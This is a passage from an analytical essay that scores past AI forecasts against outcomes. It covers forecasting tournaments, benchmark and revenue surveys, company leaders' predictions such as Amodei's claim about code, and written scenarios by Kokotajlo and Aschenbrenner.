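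That overall result hid errors in opposite directions. The crowd underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. It also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies, though this could have been chance.

Some of the overestimates may have little to do with AI. One set of questions was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do not train AI. Others were about the number of papers that appear in a given half-year, which depends partly on conference deadlines. The crowd was too cautious on the benchmark questions, which were much closer to what people mean by AI progress.

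Accuracy was poor. Prieto used a logarithmic score, in which higher is better and zero is the score for spreading probability evenly over the whole permitted range. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Forecasts made further in advance were no less accurate, and questions with more forecasters did not have better forecasts.

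The crowd was also overconfident when it overestimated progress. In those cases, the true value fell below the crowd's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, the true value would have fallen between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

The questions may simply have been hard. In an earlier Metaculus series on AI, a group of top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, again with no sign of overall bias. Most of the tournament's deadlines also fell before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so its results are weak evidence of how well people forecast the faster progress since then.

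### Superforecasters and experts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier tournaments. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, covers the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve and includes four AI outcomes. Three of these concern the benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

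| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. On each question, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters had. The four results are closely related, because better language models raised the scores on all the tests. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore much weaker than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were independent.

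Across all the questions in the experts' fields, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, and the experts' errors were larger. The experts expected facilities to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, and in AI the more optimistic forecasts turned out to be more accurate.

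The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters failed to beat either rule. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

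This comparison covers every topic in the tournament. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong. Simple rules are still a useful standard for judging an expert's forecast, because anyone can extend a trend and the expert adds nothing unless their forecast is more accurate.

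Participants' accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their long-term forecasts. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy so far and compared the groups' estimates of the main risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Only 38 questions had resolved, so the comparison could have missed a weak link, but so far there is little reason to prefer the long-term views of the most accurate participants.

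One question still pending is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts gave it 9%. Both groups will score well if he does not (0.0001 for the superforecasters and 0.008 for the experts) and very badly if he does (0.98 and 0.83).

### Forecasts for a single year

A survey of people who follow AI closely produced much better forecasts of benchmarks. In AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, recruited most respondents through its newsletter and social media. They were an unusual group, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such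 as human extinction.

The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the true value. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of these ranges should have contained it.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
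|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
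| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The median FrontierMath forecast was within a percentage point of the outcome, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median combined people who answered before the announcement, who were about 30% too low, with people who answered afterwards, who were about 10% too high.

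The largest error on a benchmark was on Cybench. Some respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at breaking into computers attracts scrutiny. Others talked about how difficult the tasks were and did not look at how fast scores had been rising.

The most striking error was in the revenue forecast, which was too low. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales multiplied up to a full year, so it rises quickly in a growing company. The survey's starting figure was too low because the number for OpenAI dated from August 2024, but correcting it would not have made the forecast accurate. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Combined revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, so tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew almost fivefold.

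Respondents made the opposite mistake about public opinion, expecting the share of Americans most worried about technology to grow about fivefold when it grew by roughly half. Some had predicted a surge of concern over lost jobs and AI safety, but no such surge happened in 2025.

The survey also covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance of the same for models' ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score for these median forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. Respondents particularly underestimated how much AI could help non-experts create a biological threat.

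These forecasters were unusually bullish about HLMI, but those who expected it by 2030 scored about the same on the benchmark questions as those who expected it later. One reason is that people who agree about benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores mean, and a year of results cannot settle that disagreement. For example, Eli Lifland expects AGI within years, while Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, expects it to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards AGI.

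### The standing panel

LEAP asks the same panel new questions every month, so it can show how individuals change their minds. Its survey of AGI dates ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The superforecasters' median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, although superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in the 2022 tournament. The experts gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All these figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and without that assumption the chance by 2039 falls to about 20%. Most of the panel therefore thinks AGI within five years is unlikely but possible.

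The same survey asked for forecasts of the 80% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 hours from superforecasters and 3 hours from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median and close to the other two, and the Forecasting Research Institute pointed out that more than seven months of the year remained.

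A longer-term question on the same measure is still open. The median expert expected the 80% time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the public by 2037. The Mythos result is less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours.

Panelists have raised their expectations of AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters had underestimated AI by more, so their larger shift is a good sign. Most individuals changed their answers by less than one point.

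*Introducing LEAP* first reported a "23% chance" of rapid progress by 2030, but the institute's correction made clear that this was a forecast of how panelists would vote. The critic who prompted the correction also objected that even the "slow" scenario was fairly ambitious. In it, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no option for anything less. One of LEAP's creators replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered slower progress than the text described, and agreed that summaries should make this clear. But the names of the options could still have influenced people. A panelist who reads that such abilities count as slow progress may conclude that the experts who wrote the question expect more. LEAP's questions about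 AGI dates and benchmarks don't have this problem.

### Scoring the panel's short-term forecasts

Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and compared some of its forecasts with events in October 2026. He gives his own forecasts for the two benchmarks in the table below, and they were higher than most of the panel's.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
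| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most panelists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

By January 2025, respondents to the AI Digest survey had correctly forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year. In or after August 2025, with more evidence available, Todd forecast a lower score for the end of 2026, and most of the panel's forecasts were lower still. Following AI closely and extending recent trends seem to have mattered more than a good general forecasting record.

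Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. He also thought too much in percentage points. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% can take about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, so someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two will guess far too low.

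Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and they did so only slightly.

Todd's method makes forecasts look slower than they were, because it includes some whose deadlines haven't passed. A forecast for the end of 2026 can already prove too slow, but not yet too fast. Todd suspects that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 will prove too high. But some of the misses are too large for this bias to explain, such as a forecast of 32% for a score that has already reached 94%.

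The panel's expectations about the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters, including Todd, did not expect AI to have a large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd found no such effect.

### Where the errors fall

Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores in the Metaculus tournament, the 2022 tournament and LEAP. The AI Digest respondents came closest, but their clearest benchmark errors were also underestimates, except on SWE-bench Verified. Revenue forecasts were too low in both studies that collected them. Forecasts of social effects were more mixed. People overestimated public concern, slightly underestimated the use of AI at work, and were right that employment and output would not change much in the short term.

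Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less well than benchmark scores partly because there is less good data to extrapolate from. Benchmarks usually have a series of past scores, and many of the worst benchmark forecasts came from people who did not extrapolate from them. This makes benchmark errors easier to correct than errors about real-world effects.

A forecast of AGI depends on both kinds of judgement. LEAP's test for AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so high scores on mathematics and programming tests are not enough to meet it. Someone who expected those scores in 2030 but saw them in 2026 has good reason to move their AGI date earlier, but not by the full four years, because the tests may not have measured some of the remaining obstacles.

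The revenue errors are even weaker evidence about monopoly. AI Digest's question covered the combined sales of three companies, and the superforecasters' $90 billion figure covered two. Combined revenue can grow fivefold in a year whether one company takes nearly all of it or the companies share it equally.

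## Public predictions by company leaders, investors and critics

Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic, but their predictions are harder to grade than those of survey respondents because most come from interviews or social media posts and have no resolution criteria. Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on a single word such as "may", or on whether "the code" means one company's code or everyone's.

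### Predictions whose deadlines have passed

The table below gives the wording of six well-known statements. The prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, appears in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions. Elon Musk's is in a list that jessicata, a writer on the forum LessWrong, compiles every year. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Dario Amodei's prediction is in the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The one by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, is in an interview transcript from The Singju Post (2025). Todd quotes the sixth statement, a reply to Schmidt by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry.

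| Speaker | Wording | Deadline | Outcome | Why it is hard to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed | Better at reading scans, or at the whole job? |
| Musk, March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Missed | AI beats everyone at some tasks and fails at others |
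| Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Disputed | "May" is compatible with any outcome |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Missed on most readings | Which code, and whose? |
| Schmidt, mid-2025 | "world class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based" | Mid-2026 | Right, or a few months early | No test for a "world class" mathematician |
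| Marcus, in reply | Schmidt's forecast is "pure fantasy" | None | Wrong in substance | No date or probability |

AI Forecast Ledger graded Hinton's prediction by whether AI had displaced radiologists. It had not. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But Hinton predicted what deep learning would be able to do, and the number of radiologists also depends on the demand for scans and on what hospitals choose to buy. The forecast still fails if "do better than radiologists" means doing their whole job, which no system could do in 2021. The verdict is less clear if Hinton meant only reading certain kinds of scan.

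Musk has changed his predicted dates several times. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reports that in 2022 he thought AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In 2025 he said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". He looks set to miss that deadline too, with less than four weeks of 2026 left. If he does, his "for sure", read as a probability of about 100%, would get a Brier score of about 1, the worst possible.

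Altman also said that agents may "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. That is fair if he meant companies in general, but less so if one company is enough, because Anthropic's engineers began producing noticeably more code in 2025, when its Claude models started running code themselves. Since Altman said only that this "may" happen, he could defend the statement whatever the outcome.

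Schmidt's prediction was much better. The podcast Moonshots (2025) recorded his interview on 5 June 2025 and released it in July, so the year he gave ended in June or July 2026. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry in 2026, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September. If only the second result is impressive enough to count, Schmidt's date was about three months too early. On a strict reading, Marcus would then be right about the date, but "pure fantasy" would still be a poor description because the result came only about three months late.

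Another forecast about mathematics shows how a score for a single year can mislead. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36, while someone who said 1% would score 0.0001. Yet AI solved one of the problems nine months after his deadline. Scoring the same people on several deadlines would have shown that McLau was much closer to the actual date than someone who expected it to take decades.

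Marcus has done better with narrower claims. He predicted that no AI system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks, known as the Marcus–Brundage tasks, by the end of 2025. This prediction is marked "correct" in jessicata's list, although a commenter thought one of Anthropic's models could probably pass a task the list counted as failed.

### Amodei's forecast about code

Amodei made his forecast on 10 March 2025, in answer to a question about jobs. He thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it in 12 months. He also said programmers would still have to specify what an application should do and judge whether its design was secure.

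When Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, he did not say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced", a broader claim than his words required. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

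In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim using public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He estimated that AI wrote about half of the company's merged code, meaning code that engineers had accepted into a shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. The share was closer to 90% if he included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts used once and thrown away.

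Several sources give later figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the company's own count of merged code. DX (2025), which studies software developers' productivity, asked developers at 266 companies how much of their merged code AI had written. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) covers more than 400 companies. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports Google's figure.

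| Code | Date | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code at Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Low single digits |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | October 2025 | About 90% |
| Merged code at 266 companies | Last quarter of 2025 | 22% |
| New code at Google | April 2026 | 75% |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | More than 80% |
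| Code at more than 400 companies | Second quarter of 2026 | 52% |

Amodei's forecast was badly wrong about the software industry, where the share was still only about half nine months after his deadline. It was too early about merged code at Anthropic, which in May 2026, fourteen months after he spoke, could say only that the share was above 80%. The company considers that figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and because some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by a person. The forecast holds up best if it covers only certain teams or includes throwaway scripts, but few people who heard it would have understood it that way.

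The direction of the forecast was right, as Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about fifteen months. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, had not written any code himself for more than two months. Someone who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 because AI wrote so little of the company's code would have been badly wrong about the following year, although the forecast did miss its September date.

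Greenblatt took Amodei's "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance within six months, which gives the missed prediction a Brier score of 0.42. He thought the miss should shift a reader's trust towards his own, more sceptical view by a little over a factor of two. He was more concerned that Amodei had not clearly admitted the miss.

The figures for the wider industry are also less precise than they look. They rely on developers' own reports, and developers have a reason to exaggerate if their employer rewards the use of AI. DX's newsletter put the share for the first quarter of 2026 at 27%, but a later report put it at 34% (DX, 2026).

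Even an exact figure would not show how much work AI had replaced, because AI tends to write longer code than people do and makes code of little value easy to produce. Researchers studying the coding platform GitHub found that AI assisted with nearly 30% of US coding in late 2024 but had raised programmers' productivity by only 3.6%, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. So the forecast could have come true in full even if AI was not close to replacing software engineers.

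### The State of AI Report's record

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has a more complete record than any of these individuals. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and Benaich's team grades all of them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half.

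The team grades its own predictions, and its judgement matters most for partial hits. Only eight of the first 59 predictions were partial hits, but the ten from 2025 included five, along with two hits and three misses. The success rate for 2025 is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits.

The 48% figure is hard to judge without knowing how often the predicted events normally happen. Most of the predictions are about unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a benchmark being beaten within a year. Being right about half the time is excellent if such events normally happen one time in ten, but poor if they happen most of the time. The predictions also don't include probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or check their calibration.

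Predictions from 2018 to 2024 about what companies would do had a 75% success rate, with partial hits counted as half, compared with 44% for hardware and 38% for both investment and geopolitics. Investment and geopolitics had only four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would have raised either category's rate from 38% to 63%.

Many of the failed predictions were too early. In 2023 the team predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model, but this happened later. In other cases the team identified the right trend but the wrong company, as with a prediction about Apple and AI that runs on personal devices. A forecast of an AI monopoly can fail in the same way if it names the company that will win.

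### Why lists of failed predictions have no hit rate

Many people know these predictions from collections of mistakes. Marcus's *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame* includes Hinton's prediction alongside Musk's 2019 promise of Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* lists 13 more statements, including some by Marcus and by Transformer's own staff.

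Lists of failed predictions can show that a particular person was wrong, but not how often people like that are wrong. Suppose company leaders make 200 predictions and 150 come true. Someone who picks the 20 worst will publish a list of 20 failures, and the list would be just as long if only 50 had come true. Calculating a hit rate requires all the predictions, or a sample that someone chose before knowing the outcomes.

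Lists that include successes can have a similar problem. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven predictions it lists, and only one of those was correct. But the website collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold claims get more attention than cautious ones. The correct prediction was the side that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and not a company leader, took in a bet about whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

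Most of the 2025 predictions that jessicata graded overestimated AI. She describes her list as a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive AI.

Forecasters who grade themselves can choose which of their claims to remember. In 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, Marcus wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that all 25 of his predictions for the year seemed to be on track. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". An error of two years is large for him, since he forecasts AI as capable as Nobel laureates within two to four years.

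### Inside knowledge and reasons to exaggerate

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits the rule if it refers to Anthropic, but not if it refers to the whole industry. Schmidt similarly said in his 2025 interview that the timelines people in San Francisco gave for superintelligence were probably off by a factor of one and a half to two.

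These corrections are much smaller than complaints about hype usually suggest. But Todd's correction is an impression from about 18 months of unusually fast progress, not the result of a complete count of predictions. It may also not apply to longer forecasts. A company leader who talks about the next six months may already have seen the model in question, while a five-year forecast depends on research that nobody has done yet. Multiplying "two years" by Todd's range would give two to six years, but there is no evidence yet that the rule works for forecasts that long.

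Company leaders have information that outsiders lack, because they see models before release and know how much computing power their company has ordered. Outsiders could not properly check Amodei's forecast when he made it. Claude was writing a low share of merged code at the time, but Anthropic did not publish that figure until 2026. Less senior staff also have this advantage. In 2025 Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By then METR had found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours about half the time, but that at an 80% success rate the figure was about three hours. The prediction was therefore right at a 50% success rate but wrong at 80%.

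AI company leaders have strong reasons to exaggerate how close AGI is. Their companies need investors to pay for data centres long before the revenue arrives, and they compete for researchers who want to work on something historic. A forecast of AGI within a few years helps attract both. Greenblatt pointed out that Amodei benefits if people believe that AI is progressing quickly and that his earlier predictions came true.

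This makes a leader's optimism weaker evidence, though not worthless. For example, suppose a company head who expects AGI within three years has a 90% chance of saying so in public, and one who doesn't expect it has a 60% chance of saying the same. The claim is then only 1.5 times as likely to come from a leader who believes it as from one who doesn't. Specific figures that others can check are better evidence. Greenblatt says he believes precise claims in Anthropic's formal safety documents but puts little trust in Amodei's offhand remarks.

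A forecaster's incentives also don't reliably predict whether a forecast will be too early or too late. In 2025 OpenAI, which had much to gain from hype, said it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, so the forecast was too cautious by more than a year.

Critics have interests too. Marcus ended his essay on the failure of scaling by looking for investors in alternative approaches to AI. It therefore helps to look for forecasts that go against what the forecaster's position would suggest. Greenblatt, for example, criticized Anthropic's forecasts but still thought in 2025 that AI at least as capable as the company described was more likely than not within ten years.

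### Predictions still pending

The deadlines for the best-known forecasts of AGI and superintelligence by company leaders have not yet passed. Altman made his forecast in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*. *'It's Soon'* (Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported the forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported the one by Legg, Hassabis's co-founder.

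| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence possibly in "a few thousand days" | 2030 for 2,000 days, 2038 for 5,000 | No number of days and no definition |
| Amodei, March 2025 | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in two to four years, with 70 to 80% confidence | March 2027 to March 2029 | Unclear which year the confidence refers to |
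| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI within two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 | Who decides that AI has every human cognitive ability? |
| Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | End of 2027 | No agreed test for "Minimal AGI" |
| State of AI Report | "AGI 2027" | End of 2027 | No definition of AGI |

Amodei's "country of geniuses" means millions of copies of an AI that is as intelligent as Nobel laureates in many fields and can do any remote work. He and his company, Anthropic, have given several dates for it. Early in 2025 he said that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. In March he said two to four years. That month Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", its term for the same thing, in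 late 2026 or early 2027. A grader could therefore declare the forecast a failure in early 2027, at the end of 2027 or in March 2029.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes Anthropic's forecast testable. Greenblatt argues that powerful AI should at least be able to do AI research with virtually no human help, at a pace comparable to human researchers'. If AI clearly cannot do this by the start of July 2027, he would count the forecast as wrong. He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If it fails, the result would favour his estimate over Anthropic's by about 1.9 to 1 (0.94 to 0.50), but if it comes true, the result would favour Anthropic's by more than 8 to 1.

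In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That is far from virtually all of it, but Claude's share of the company's merged code rose from a few per cent to about half in the eight months after February 2025. It is therefore unclear whether Claude will reach that level in the remaining nine months.

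In 2025, Hassabis said that AGI was probably three to five years away, or roughly 2028 to 2030. In October 2026, he said he was "updating nearer and nearer", but his new range of late 2028 to late 2029 has almost the same midpoint. AGI looks closer in the new forecast mostly because time has passed since the earlier one.

Legg's forecast is the easiest of these to score because it has a probability and a single deadline. It predicts Minimal AGI, by which he means AI that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. That is a lower bar than matching skilled people at nearly all of them. The forecast's Brier score will be 0.12 if Minimal AGI arrives by the deadline and 0.42 if it doesn't.

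## Detailed written forecasts checked against events

A forecast such as Legg's gives one probability and one deadline, so nobody can score it until the deadline passes. Other forecasters write out what they expect for each year, including how much AI companies will earn, how well models will do on particular tests and how governments will react. Readers can check these details as their dates arrive, without waiting for the forecast's final date.

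A scenario with many details is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If 20 details each have an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. But about 16 should be right, and if only eight are, the forecaster probably misunderstood where things were heading. A scenario can therefore be informative even if it doesn't come true exactly as written. However, its early details are evidence about the ending only if people who disagree about the ending would also have disagreed about those details.

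### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025), a reviewer picked out 35 predictions from its account of 2022 to 2024 and graded them:

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
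| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect for years further ahead. With two points for a correct prediction and one for an ambiguous one, the average is 1.34 out of 2. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he made them an average of 36 years ahead.

These grades are rough. The reviewer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. The reviewer thought Kokotajlo was clearly wrong to predict that hype would begin to fade in 2024, but a commenter thought he was exactly right.

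Kokotajlo reviewed the scenario himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). His best predictions were about what engineers would build. He expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then let the chatbots write notes to themselves before answering, and then combine several models into "bureaucracies" in which one model checks another's work. Developers now call the notes chain of thought and the bureaucracies agent frameworks. Kokotajlo made these predictions by asking what the obvious next step would be at each stage, though he thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

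He did worse on society and chip supply. He expected AI propaganda to help split the internet, with liberals and conservatives in the West using separate technology by 2026. He also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists two events that happened much earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, not 2025.

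People still read this scenario partly because its predictions turned out well, so it isn't a fair sample of forecasts, just as a list of famous failures isn't. Kokotajlo thinks his record should make people trust *AI 2027* somewhat more, but notes that the newer scenario covers more technological changes in less time, including an intelligence explosion.

### Situational Awareness

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay with dated forecasts. He measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. He estimated that each was growing by half an order of magnitude (about 3.2 times) a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. Adding the gains from letting models reason for longer and use tools, he projected a total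 gain of about five orders of magnitude from GPT-4's release in 2023 to 2027. He called it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by then.

Most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026, according to Dubach (2026) in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner had suggested that models would improve greatly if they could think about a problem for much longer, and OpenAI released its first such model within months. He had predicted that the next generation or two of models would master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science on which the best score was then about 60%. Scores passed 88% about 18 months later. He had also expected electricity to limit data centre construction more than chips would, and technology companies have since ordered gas plants to generate their own power. Dubach adds that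 anyone who read industry newsletters and chip makers' investor presentations could have worked out most of this.

The political forecasts did much worse. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the leading AI laboratories into a national project by 2027 or 2028, Congress to provide trillions of dollars, and democracies to form a coalition. By May 2026 none of this had happened. He also expected tighter controls on chip exports, but the government loosened them. Some of his deadlines have not yet passed. He was also recommending the national project, which makes it hard to tell whether his forecast was wrong or the government rejected his proposal.

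Aschenbrenner extrapolated AI revenue to $100 billion a year by mid-2026. The forecast looked clearly too high that spring, when the blog Second Thoughts put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. By August their combined revenue had reached $100 billion, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The forecast was therefore almost exactly right if it covers both companies, but too optimistic if one company had to reach that figure alone.

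Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner were both much better at predicting what engineers would build than how governments and the public would respond. This is a reason to be more doubtful of any forecast in which one company or country takes control, because that outcome also depends on political decisions.

### How the authors grade AI 2027

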